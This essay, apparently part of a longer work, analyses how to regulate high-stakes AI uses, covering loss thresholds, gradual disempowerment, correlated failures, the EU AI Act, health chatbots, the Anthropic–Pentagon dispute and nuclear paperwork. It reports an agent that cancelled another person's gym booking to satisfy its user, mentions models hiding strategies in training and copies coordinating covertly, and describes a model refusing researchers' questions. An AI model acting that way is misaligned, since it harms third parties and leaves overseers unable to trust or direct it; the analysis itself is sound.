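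Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as a hostile agent could. They then consider Z, the smallest number of bad actions that would cause an unacceptable outcome. A high-stakes setting is one in which Z is very small. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, errs in at most one in 1,000, and would need 50 bad actions to sabotage a project. It would take at most about ten bad actions, too few to sabotage it. If one bad action were enough, the same error rate would give no protection.

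Two of the four claims fail in such a setting. By definition, the setting does not tolerate errors, and continued training cannot keep errors rare enough if the first one may be the disaster. Buhl and colleagues expect that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not be in low-stakes settings. They also say even the low-stakes argument is not strong with current techniques, partly because nobody can yet guarantee that a model does not hold back useful strategies during training.

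Their example shows that a field's importance is a poor guide to the stakes. Research on advanced AI is highly consequential, yet this setting might be low-stakes because its developers built it that way. The stakes would rise if someone later connected the datacentre to the internet, even if the model stayed the same. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects that alignment safety cases mostly justify a system after its development, whereas safety-critical industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

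### How large the loss has to be

Christiano's definition contains no figure for "very little". A simple comparison of expected values supplies one. Suppose that on each use a trained model fails with probability p_T and an assurable design with a smaller probability p_A. A failure costs L in either case, and the trained model is worth g more per use when nothing goes wrong, because it is faster or more capable. Measured against an assurable design that never fails, the trained model is worth g − p_T·L per use and the actual assurable design −p_A·L. The assurable design is better when

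L > g / (p_T − p_A).

As an illustration with invented figures, let g be £10, p_T one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) and p_A one in a million (10⁻⁶). The difference between the probabilities is 0.000099, so the threshold is about £101,000. If a failure costs more than that, the operator should choose the assurable design. The threshold moves a great deal with p_T:

| Failure probability of the trained model | Loss above which the assurable design is better |
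|---|---|
| 10⁻² | £1,000 |
| 10⁻⁴ | £101,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | £1.1 million |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | £10 million |
| 10⁻⁶ or less | No loss is large enough |

Testers usually know only an upper bound on p_T. After 30,000 trials without a failure, the rule of three gives a bound of 10⁻⁴, but the true value could be much lower, so £101,000 is the lowest plausible threshold. The trained model is the better choice for losses below that amount, but the tests don't establish which choice is better for larger losses. A cautious regulator could treat the bound as the true value. A developer who disliked the result could then raise the threshold to £1.1 million by running ten times as many trials without a failure.

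Someone who wants only the best average result would use an average estimate of p_T instead of a bound. An observer who started by thinking every value of p_T equally likely would estimate it at about one in 30,000, which gives a threshold of about £309,000. The difference between £101,000 and £309,000 comes entirely from how cautious the regulator chooses to be.

Both figures assume that conditions in operation resemble those in the tests. If they do not, and the model fails once in a hundred uses, the threshold drops to £1,000. The assurable design may also fail more often than its proof implies. If its specification left something out and p_A is 5 × 10⁻⁵, the threshold in the first example roughly doubles, to £200,000.

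A loss of £101,000 is a bad house fire, not a catastrophe, so the formula does not explain why the law should require assurable designs only where failure would be catastrophic. A better explanation is that operators can handle ordinary losses themselves. A company that would have to pay for a house fire, or whose insurer would, already has a reason to do this calculation. But a company with assets of £50 million can lose only that much in a £10 billion accident. Suppose the two designs differ by one failure in ten million uses. With g still at £10, the threshold is £100 million. The company's maximum loss is below that, so it would choose the trained model, even though the public would be much better off with the assurable one.

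### What irreversibility adds

The formula treats two losses of £1 million alike even if only one can be repaired. The proposals put "irreversible" beside "catastrophic" on the view that the unrepairable loss is worse. But Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. Someone who plays tennis instead of working, for example, never gets the afternoon back. A rule against irreversible failures would therefore cover every failure if read literally.

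Sunstein, a legal scholar, finds two meanings that are more useful. One is the loss of something that differs in kind from what money can buy, such as a species, though this does not make it infinitely valuable. The other is the loss of flexibility. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) laid the foundations of the economic theory of this loss. Henry's example was a planned ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they do not dislike risk.

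A forest example in OECD's *Quasi-option value* shows why. An owner can keep a forest or clear it for farming, but will learn only later how valuable the forest is. Keeping it permanently yields 320 if its value turns out high and 60 if it turns out low. Waiting and then clearing it yields 140. With even odds (assumed here for simplicity), committing now to keep the forest forever yields 190 on average. An owner who waits can keep the forest if its value is high and clear it if its value is low, which yields 230 on average. Suppose clearing it today yields a certain 200. That is more than the owner would get by committing to keep it, but 30 less than by waiting. The difference of 30 is the *quasi-option value*, or option value for short, which the owner loses by clearing the forest now.

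A grid operator might be in the same position if it plans to replace its control-room staff with a trained model and could not rebuild their skills later. Suppose waiting for better evidence about the model has an option value of £4 per use. Deploying it now is then worth only £6 more than the assurable design, and the threshold falls from £101,000 to about £61,000.

This reasoning works only if the operator learns something by waiting. *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) explains that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time whether or not the development goes ahead. Some knowledge about AI arrives this way, for example when researchers elsewhere learn to inspect trained models. But people learn a system's failure rates largely by using it, so an operator who only waits will not learn them. A trial in a setting where failures are survivable would help, if that setting is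 similar enough to the intended one.

Caution can also cause irreversible losses. The OECD chapter notes that acting on climate change has unrecoverable costs, while waiting allows irreversible warming. Similarly, if a regulator bans a medical model that would have caught more strokes, some patients die who would have lived. The option value may also be modest. An early study of Costa Rican forests, cited by the OECD, found that it mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuation of the forest right. If the same is true of AI, a regulator should put more effort into estimating the loss than the option value.

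Sunstein's other meaning sets no threshold, and he presents it only as a way of thinking about certain harms. It seems to fit human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI best. Nobody could compensate the victims of either or apply lessons from the failure, and these are the cases where "irreversible" adds most to "catastrophic".

### Harms that add up

A rule applied to one failure at a time will miss harms that are small individually but add up. Christiano conceded this about his own definition. He imagined a world full of safeguards, where any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. No single decision there is high-stakes, but things can still get steadily worse if people cannot understand what the AI is doing.

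*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes *decisive* risks, in which a very powerful AI causes a sudden disaster, from *accumulative* ones, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a shock makes it collapse. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risks to greenhouse gases, where each emission is minor but the total may be disastrous. In her thought experiment, set in 2040, years of deepfakes, hacked household devices, surveillance and lost jobs have weakened trust and stability. A cyberattack then blacks out parts of three continents, markets collapse, riots spread and regional conflicts turn into larger wars. A use-based rule might have protected the grid's controllers, but it would not have covered most of what made the blackout so damaging, because a model that writes advertisements or screens job applicants belongs in the lighter tier.

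Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could gradually lose their influence for good without any malfunction. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on people's work. About 60% of US national income has gone to labour for over a century, and workers' spending steers what firms produce. If AI becomes cheaper than workers, firms that replace their staff will outcompete those that don't. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits will have less reason to listen to its citizens. Pressure in one area also spreads to the others.

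This case is harder to fit into the division than Kasirzadeh's because every system does what its owner wants, so nothing corresponds to p_T. Requiring assurable designs would not help, since a formally verified accounting program can put as many bookkeepers out of work as a trained model can.

Both scenarios may be too gloomy. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that they contain only feedback that makes things worse, and that they show a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to organise and fight over AI, perhaps before its most advanced forms arrive, because they respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated some of this, arguing that companies will use their growing wealth to influence policy and opinion, and that AI will give states new power over their citizens,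 so opposition becomes harder as the need for it grows. Both sides rely on scenarios and historical analogies, with little measurement. Jedlička's objection is a reasonable argument that the decline is less likely, but a test that examines each use separately would still miss the decline if it occurred.

Supporters of the division can answer that accumulating harm needs a different policy tool. Kasirzadeh herself proposes a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings, alongside central oversight of the most advanced systems. For gradual loss of control, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise emphasizes downstream measures to manage how society adopts AI and to meet people's needs. This answer is fair as long as nobody presents the high-stakes tier as protection against every catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues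 think no one yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the decline they describe.

### Copies that fail together

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released an update to its software for Windows computers, which its *Executive Summary* (2024) describes as part of regular operations. The update crashed the computers, and according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*, more than 8 million systems began restarting over and over. Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* reports that the failure hit airlines, banks and health services. The fault was small. SecurityWeek explains that the program that checked the update and the program that interpreted it worked from different inputs, that the interpreter could read beyond the end of its data, and that a test for this was missing.

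The CrowdStrike outage is a precedent for what one fault can do when millions of machines share it. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*, computers running Linux or macOS did not use the faulty file and kept working. The error was in conventional software, so the outage is not evidence that trained models are unreliable.

Suppose people use a model a billion times a day, and each use has a one in a million chance of an error that costs £10. If the errors are independent, about 1,000 will happen every day, costing about £10,000. If instead all the copies share one fault, and something triggers it everywhere on one day in a million, the average cost is still £10,000 a day, but it comes as a single loss of £10 billion. The threshold formula gives the same result in both cases if the regulator applies it to each use, because p_T and L are the same.

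The true loss is probably more than £10 billion, because shared failures also leave people without a backup. When one airline's computers fail, its passengers can often fly with another, but not if every airline's computers fail at once.

The regulator can fix the formula by counting each release of the software as one use. Suppose a bad update costs £100 on each of 8 million machines, or £800 million in total, and the earlier probabilities now apply to each update. The assurable method of preparing updates is then better unless the ordinary method is worth at least £79,200 more per update. A security company in a hurry to block a new attack might well claim that the ordinary method is worth that much more.

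Trained models are exposed to this problem because a developer can run many copies of one model, and an input that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others. Buhl and colleagues list a more worrying version, in which runs of the same system might coordinate without exchanging messages. Their calculation treats each run of the research agent as isolated, but with such coordination, errors could build up across runs until they reach Z.

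Assurable designs can share faults too. If every chemical plant installed the same verified controller and its specification had a gap, they could all fail in the same conditions despite the proof. Using more than one design helps, and so does a gradual release, which keeps k small in Christiano's terms. If CrowdStrike had sent its update to 1% of those machines and waited, the loss in the illustration would have been £8 million.

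### Four hard cases

| Use | One failure | Can anyone correct it in time? | The same failure everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical triage advice | A patient may die | Not for that patient | Patients with the same symptoms all get the same bad advice |
| Credit scoring | A lender wrongly refuses a loan | Usually, with compensation | The same people can borrow nowhere, or many lenders misjudge the same risk |
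| Election-information chatbot | A voter goes to the wrong place | Not after the polls close | Lost votes may exceed the winning margin |
| Code for a widely installed update | A computer crashes | Usually within days | Airlines, banks and hospitals stop together |

Triage advice in a single clinic can reasonably stay in the ordinary tier if trials support it, even though wrong advice can cause death. Deaths from drugs and cars are irreversible too, and regulators accept some of them on the strength of trials and accident records. To illustrate one definition of risk, Kasirzadeh multiplies a 1% chance of wrong medical advice by an average liability claim of $500,000, for an expected cost of $5,000 per consultation. If an assurable system gave wrong advice only 0.1% of the time, the trained model would have to be worth $4,500 more per consultation to justify using it. The real figure must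 be much lower, since most wrong advice never leads to a claim. A national helpline is harder to place than a single clinic, because a bad new version could misdirect thousands of callers before anyone noticed the deaths in the statistics.

Credit scoring is easier to classify. A wrongful refusal harms the applicant, but the lender can correct the record and pay compensation, and there are enough decisions for statisticians to measure the error rate. Credit scoring becomes high-stakes only if so many lenders rely on one model that its errors threaten the banking system, and financial regulators are better placed than AI regulators to judge that.

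For the election chatbot, the date matters more than the subject. In an ordinary month, its developer can fix a wrong address before anyone needs it. On polling day, 10,000 misdirected voters could change a result that depends on 2,000 votes, and a correction the next morning would come too late. Here g is tiny, because looking up an address in an official table of polling stations works at least as well as asking a language model. The chatbot's owner would lose almost nothing by using the table for such questions.

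The CrowdStrike outage is hard to classify even in hindsight. It was enormous, but about 99% of the Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). For the machines, the outage was reversible and, by most standards, not catastrophic. If the same fault had disabled hospital ventilators, it would clearly have been both irreversible and catastrophic.

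The concept therefore classifies the extreme cases clearly. Systems that protect reactors or command nuclear weapons are high-stakes even if few copies exist, because a single failure can be catastrophic. A small shop's recommender is low-stakes because its errors are minor, few people see them, and the owner can correct them. For cases in between, someone has to decide how many people a fault may reach before anyone can stop it, and that decision will be partly political. If a government set the limit at 10,000 patients, a triage model could be an ordinary product when one clinic used it but become a high-stakes system once the whole country relied on it.

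## How general-purpose models enter restricted fields

Once a regulator has decided which uses are high-stakes, someone has to keep trained models out of them. This is easy when a product does only one job, because a ship's steering controller, for example, has no use in a hospital. It is harder with a *general-purpose model*, a trained model that performs many tasks, including some its developer did not plan for. The same chatbot can write a sofa advertisement and advise a man with chest pain.

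*Leakage* occurs when trained models, or their outputs, enter uses reserved for assurable designs. Outputs count because an engineer who would never let a language model control a reactor may still rely on a document or program that the model wrote. Apart from the standards for protective systems, few rules reserve any uses yet, so most of the evidence comes from fields where such rules would probably cover some uses, such as medicine, weapons, nuclear power and safety-related software.

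### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU has tried to draw a legal line based on use. Its AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it is a regulated product that needs an outside assessor's approval, or a safety component of one. A system is also high-risk if it is meant for a listed use, such as ranking job applicants, scoring credit or triaging emergency patients. Providers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, document the system and make human oversight possible, among other duties. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 at the earliest. None of them excludes trained models, so the high-risk class is broader and less strict than a tier reserved for assurable designs, but it faces the same difficulty with a model that has no single use.

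The classification depends on the system's *intended purpose*, which the Act defines as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider". Regulators look for it in the instructions, the sales materials, the provider's public statements and the technical documentation. The definition does not include what customers do with the system. A use outside the intended purpose counts as misuse, even if it was easy to foresee.

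The provider of a general-purpose system could try to avoid high-risk classification by advertising the system for every task and forbidding the high-risk ones in its terms of service. Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is meant to prevent this. If the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, regulators will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose and classify it as high-risk. This applies above all where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A disclaimer does not help if the provider's examples or marketing promote the use it forbids.

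Suppose a company sells an assistant "for everything your office does" and its advertisement shows a manager ranking CVs, but its terms of service forbid use in recruitment. Under paragraph 12, the assistant is still high-risk. If the company withdraws the advertisement and states the limit clearly in all its materials, the assistant is probably no longer high-risk, even though the manager can still paste CVs into it. The classification depends on whether the provider's documents agree with one another. Paragraph 12 does not require the provider to find out what customers do or to block anything.

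Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a business that changes the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's obligations. The European Commission confirms that this includes general-purpose systems. For an employer that uses such a system to rank job applicants, the rule is partly fair, because only the employer knows about that use. But the employer would then have to document and answer for a model it cannot inspect. It is also unclear how much a business must do before it has "modified" the purpose, and whether pasting CVs into an unaltered chatbot is enough. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on the question.

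Providers classify their own systems, and national market surveillance authorities supervise them. An inspector can quickly compare a provider's brochure with its terms of service, but would have trouble discovering that a personnel office is using a general-purpose model in a browser, so the rule works better against careless marketing than against undisclosed use.

The guidelines are also still a draft. The European Commission published them on 19 May 2026, and the consultation closed on 23 July, according to the law firm Arendt. Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, expects the final version by the end of 2026. Even that version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

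### Health questions put to consumer chatbots

The Act places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, and many of them ask it for medical advice. In *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), OpenAI reported that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health care. About one in four of its 800 million regular users does so each week, and seven in ten of these conversations happen outside clinic hours. These are the company's own counts, and they include questions about insurance and bills. Still, if only one in a thousand of the people asking each day had an emergency, ChatGPT would be giving advice on 40,000 emergencies a day. A regulator that treated a national helpline as high-stakes because of its reach would have to justify treating ChatGPT differently.

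In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records, and stated that it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. It also left the EU out of the launch. A European regulator applying paragraph 12 would have to consider whether that statement fits a product with this name, whose users will ask it whether they need to go to the hospital.

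In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues ran a randomised trial to test how well language models help people make medical decisions. The 1,298 participants read descriptions of medical situations, drawn from a set of ten, and had to name a condition that might explain the symptoms and decide where to seek care. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever source they liked. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

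Accuracy was therefore roughly 60 percentage points lower when people used the models than when the models were tested alone. Users left out important symptoms and did not always pick the right suggestion from the several a model gave them. A regulator who looked only at tests of the models would have approved them based on much better results than the public got. These tests were also unrepresentative, but here the users, rather than the weather or traffic, made operation differ from the test. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) also cites research which found that small changes to the wording of validated medical questions cut models' accuracy by up to 38%.

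The models in the trial date from 2024, and newer ones are more capable. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on 60 written cases, each varied in 16 ways, which gave 960 responses. The system recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, but it underrated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies overall. For instance, it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two for a dangerous complication of diabetes. Written cases cannot reproduce the follow-up questions of a real conversation, and no patient took part, so the figure does not measure how often the product endangers people. It is still bad enough to call for a much better test before anyone relies on the system for triage.

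The best argument for allowing chatbots to do triage is that many people who ask one for medical advice at two in the morning have no doctor to ask. Without the chatbot, they would use a search engine, which nobody regulates as a medical device, or do nothing. Reserving triage for a carefully verified symptom checker wouldn't help much unless the checker were at least as pleasant to use as the chatbot. Otherwise, people would keep using the chatbot for triage even if every hospital followed the rule.

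### Armed forces and their suppliers' limits

An army is better placed than a patient to decide which of its AI systems need assurance. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) argued that the debate about dangerous AI had focused on whether models might help someone build biological or nuclear weapons, and had neglected existing military uses in intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance. Commercial models learn from personal data, which can help to locate and target people, and from public web pages, where an enemy can plant material to corrupt the models. The paper concluded that it may be necessary to keep military AI and personal data entirely separate from commercial models.

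That is also a division, though it is made for security reasons and does not require proof. It would cover more than the weapon. If an analyst asks a language model to summarise reports on a building and an officer orders a strike because of the summary, the model has influenced an irreversible decision, even though a person gave the order.

By 2026 the separation between general-purpose models and restricted fields had failed in the United States. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, says the Department of Defense and national security agencies had reportedly used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. In July 2025 four AI companies, including Anthropic, signed contracts with the department worth up to $200 million each. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article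 in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, repeats a report by Al Jazeera that US forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

Anthropic's terms limited this use, and the department wanted the limits removed. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* recounts that the department asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It objected to the surveillance on grounds of rights, and to the weapons because it did not believe that current frontier models are reliable enough for them. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and on 3 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

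He did so under two laws, and courts have ruled differently on the two designations. In August a federal judge in California struck down one as "unlawful retaliation", as quoted by Kelley (2026) in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, so it remains in force for now. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the company's victory in California does little for contractors who use Claude in federal work, because the government needed to win only one of the two cases. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not yet decided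 two days later, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to agree.

The department also raised concerns about reliability. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the department pointed to an agency where Claude would not answer questions from researchers, and to a possible operation that Anthropic had called a breach of its terms. The department's concern was that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during a battle. The majority found this reasonable and did not require the company to have had a hostile motive, though the dissenting judge thought the law did. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer add that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the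 government version of the model after deployment.

Anthropic feared that the model would take actions it should not, while the department feared that it would fail to act when it should. Both fears are sensible because nobody can work out how such a system will behave by inspecting it. With an assurable design, the buyer could read in the specification which orders the system will not carry out, and a court would have less to decide. The parties would still have disagreed about who may set the limit. The department has a respectable case on that question, since an elected government, unlike a supplier, answers to voters for how it fights.

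The buyer had the stronger position, which is a problem for the division. By 1 May 2026 the department had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems, Harris and Cho report, and Anthropic was not among them. In November, Emil Michael, the department's research chief, told CNBC that because weapons developers are the department's supply chain, a company that forbids weapons development is a risk to it, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Seventeen former national security officials have warned the appeals court that such a precedent would discourage AI companies from setting safeguards at all. They are arguing one side of a case, but the incentive they describe is clear. Unless a law supports it, a supplier's limit on high-stakes use lasts only as long as its largest customers accept it.

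### Records and licensing at nuclear plants

The nuclear industry is cautious about new technology, but it uses general-purpose models for paperwork. Its engineers keep trained models out of the safety systems that protect a reactor, and nobody in the industry is campaigning to let a chatbot operate the control rods.

In August 2026, Atomic Canyon and several industry groups announced that their Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) was available across the US nuclear fleet. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) describes it as an aid for finding and using the enormous number of documents a plant accumulates. It is open to plants that belong to the industry groups, which covers nearly all of the 94 US reactors. One part answers plain-language questions from regulations, standards and technical reports, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant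 for US nuclear fleet*, and another covers operating experience. NEI Magazine reports that the specialised models behind it were trained on 53 million pages of nuclear documents. Operators might reasonably prefer them to a general chatbot for that reason.

Licensing is the other task that involves heavy paperwork. The US Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Unleashes AI to Reduce Reactor Licensing Timelines* describes a demonstration in which AI tools converted a safety analysis, written for the department's own approval process, into the documents that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires for commercial reactors. Oak Ridge National Laboratory had announced a licensing partnership with Atomic Canyon a year earlier. Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025) reports a plan to combine AI with detailed simulations meant to ensure that designs are safe.

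Operators argue that these tools support qualified people and do not control plant equipment. Atomic Canyon's founder says that they help workers do more and never replace them. The tools could also improve safety, because an engineer is more likely to look up how another plant dealt with a cracked valve if the search takes only a minute. If the tool misses the relevant report, she is no worse off than if she had never searched, provided she doesn't take the lack of a result as proof that no report exists.

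Guerra and Khlaaf, in a report published by the AI Now Institute, reject the idea that licensing is paperwork. The operator must show, at every stage from design to decommissioning, that it understands and controls the plant's hazards. British regulators make this an explicit principle. Engineers work out what could go wrong, compare designs, and write down why the one they chose is safe. The document is valuable because they did that work. A model that has learned the form of such documents can produce one without anyone doing the analysis, and an omission could go unnoticed until the accident that the analysis should have prevented.

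Guerra and Khlaaf do not consider human review sufficient, because people tend to trust a machine's output over other sources, a habit known as *automation bias*. This could matter even if the model writes better than the engineer. As a hypothetical example, suppose an engineer's draft contains ten errors and a reviewer finds nine, so one remains in the licence application. A model's draft contains only five, but it reads so smoothly that the reviewer finds three, so two remain. Guerra and Khlaaf also cite a NASA review by Graydon and Lehman, who found no study of how automation affects how well people supervise safety arguments. Graydon and Lehman warn that changing the human's role in this way might set the human up to fail.

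Parts of Guerra and Khlaaf's case are dated. They cite the scores of 2024 models on factual questions that other researchers had chosen for their difficulty. They also expect carefully reviewing an AI draft to take longer than writing the document unaided, and compare this with an experiment in which AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers 19% slower. Better models weaken these points but not the argument about understanding, which would hold even if the AI drafted the document without mistakes.

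The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. When a tool converts a finished analysis from one agency's format to another's, the engineers have already done the thinking, and a reviewer can compare the two texts line by line. Asking a model to draft the hazard analysis itself is much harder to defend. Guerra and Khlaaf found an example closer to the second task in a Microsoft proposal, where the user asks the model to describe a picture from a plant's renewal application. As they point out, anyone who needs to ask that should not be working on the application.

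The models may not stay confined to documents. NEI Magazine reports that a troubleshooting assistant for NIVA is in development. An assistant that suggests why a pump has tripped will influence what operators do next, even though they still turn the switches. Argonne National Laboratory has built an AI system to help with the design and operation of plants, according to Tom's Hardware's *Government-funded AI tool developed to help monitor and manage nuclear reactors*. Idaho National Laboratory and the chip maker Nvidia go furthest, with plans to demonstrate an autonomous reactor driven by AI, as POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Power Direct* (2026) reports. A demonstration at a national laboratory is a long way from a commercial licence, but the plan shows that keeping AI away from the controls is current practice in today's fleet rather than a settled principle.

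### AI-written code in safety-related products

General-purpose models can enter restricted fields through the code they write. An engineer building a brake controller can ask a language model to write a function, paste it into the program and ship the result. The controller would comply with a ban on neural networks in the product because it contains no trained model, even though a neural network wrote part of its code. No regulator appears to publish how much of the code in certified products comes from language models, so the extent of this practice is unknown.

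Safety standards have rules for *tool qualification*, the process of showing that a tool used to make software is trustworthy enough for the job. The process becomes stricter as the tool's errors become more dangerous. A compiler, which turns a programmer's text into machine instructions, can put a fault straight into the product, so it is a much greater concern than a text editor. In civil aviation, the standard DO-178C calls for qualification when a tool removes, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. TR 5469 likewise has separate usage levels for AI used only in development.

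This condition allows engineers to use language models. If they review and test every line that the model writes, just as they would a colleague's, the tool has replaced no verification and needs no qualification. In principle the product is as safe as before, but reviewers may face far more code than they used to, and programmers are no less prone to the automation bias that worries Guerra and Khlaaf. If the same model also writes the tests, they may repeat the errors in its code. Suppose the requirement is to release the brake below 5 km/h, but the model's code uses 5 m/s, which is 18 km/h. Its tests will probably contain the same mistake, and the program will pass all of them. Separately written programs fail together more often than independence predicts, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, and this applies even more strongly to two outputs of one model.

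A defender of AI-written code can reply that the standards have never depended on who wrote a program, and that nobody can derive a human programmer's behaviour by inspecting her either. The standards apply to the program, which is a fixed text that other people can read, analyse and, if it is small enough, prove correct. I think this reply succeeds where the evidence is about the finished text, and a model that supplied a checkable proof with its code would strengthen it. The reply is weaker where the assurance relied on an unstated assumption that the author understood the code. If a fault appears after five years in service, someone will have to know why the function waits 40 milliseconds before it acts, and it won't help her to learn only that a model wrote it that way.

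A verified brake controller is an assurable design even if a language model wrote the first draft, so AI-written code is not automatically leakage. But if engineers verify the controller less thoroughly because the code looks clean and the deadline is near, the model's mistakes can affect the brake.

### Broken rules, missing rules and what can be done

Some uses of general-purpose models in restricted fields break a rule. An employer who ranks applicants with a system sold for other purposes, and ignores the resulting duties, will violate the AI Act once those duties apply. An engineer who skips a required review of AI-written code already violates the safety standard. More inspectors and heavier penalties could reduce both violations, but they would not stop a man from asking ChatGPT about his chest pain, since no rule forbids it. The AI Act also does not apply to systems used exclusively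 for military purposes, and the rules for protective systems do not cover the first draft of a licence application. In these cases, the existing rules have the wrong scope or no rule exists.

| Route | What existing rules leave open | Measure most likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Private use of a chatbot that its provider does not sell for diagnosis | Access limits set by the provider |
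| Armed forces | Any lawful use that the buyer wants | Procurement rules set by the legislature |
| Nuclear records and licensing | Drafting and advice outside the safety function | Conditions in the plant's licence or in its purchasing |
| AI-written code | A tool whose output engineers are supposed to verify | Tool qualification, or full verification of the output |

*Access limits* are restrictions that the provider builds into the service, such as a filter that recognises a medical emergency and tells the user to call an ambulance. They reach individuals, whom no inspector will ever visit. But because emergencies are rare, even an accurate filter raises mostly false alarms. With the 40,000 daily emergencies among 40 million users assumed earlier, a filter that caught 99% of emergencies and wrongly flagged 1% of other users would catch 39,600 emergencies and raise about 400,000 false alarms,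 or ten for every real one. That may be tolerable if the alarm is a sentence of advice, but not if the filter ends the conversation. People annoyed by the filter could also move to a model that anyone can download and run without one.

Procurement rules suit armed forces and nuclear operators because these are few, buy under contract and have officials who can refuse a purchase. A legislature could, for example, require assured components for weapons release and leave the choice of supplier open. But governments can also use their purchasing power to oppose restrictions. In the Anthropic dispute, the US government used a procurement law to exclude a supplier that insisted on limits. How much protection procurement rules offer therefore depends on who writes them. For nuclear plants, the useful condition would concern people more than software. A regulator could require that a named engineer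 be able to defend every step of a safety analysis in person, without consulting the document, whoever or whatever drafted it.

Liability works best against businesses. Article 25 is a step towards it because it holds a company that changes a system's purpose responsible as if it had built the system. The threat of paying for the damage should persuade most employers to read the terms of service. Liability does little for a patient who has used a chatbot and misled himself, and armies are hard to sue. It fails for catastrophes because, as already explained, a company cannot lose more than it owns.

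Tool qualification is the most precise of these measures but covers the least. Engineers qualify a particular version of a tool for a particular function, and must reassess it when either changes. A language model has no complete specification to qualify it against, and its provider may replace it several times a year. Until that changes, a safety engineer should treat it as an unqualified tool and verify everything it produces. The time spent on verification will determine how much time the model saves overall.

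## When the danger lies in the model and not in its use

In most of the cases so far, a person brought the trained model into the restricted field, by asking it about chest pain or pasting its code into a brake controller. An agent can enter a restricted field without anyone's help. ITWeb's *AI risk moves from what agents can see to what they can* retells how a software developer in Melbourne asked his personal agent to book him into a morning gym class. He was fourth on the waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him up. It replied that it already had, by cancelling the booking of the person in first place. The booking software never checked that people were cancelling their own reservations, and the agent could not undo the cancellation.

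Nobody would put gym bookings in a high-stakes tier, and the harm here was one missed class. But the assigned use did not limit what the agent did, and this is the basis of the deepest objection to use-based tiers:

1. A use-based tier assumes that the harm a system can do follows from the use somebody has assigned to it.
2. A capable agent with tools can act outside its assigned use.
3. Some of the actions open to it there could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm.
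4. An agent in a use that regulators class as low-stakes can therefore cause high-stakes harm, without ever having had to meet the high-stakes requirements.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true. The evidence for the second has been strong since the summer of 2026, but the evidence for the third is much weaker.

### Whether harm follows the assigned use

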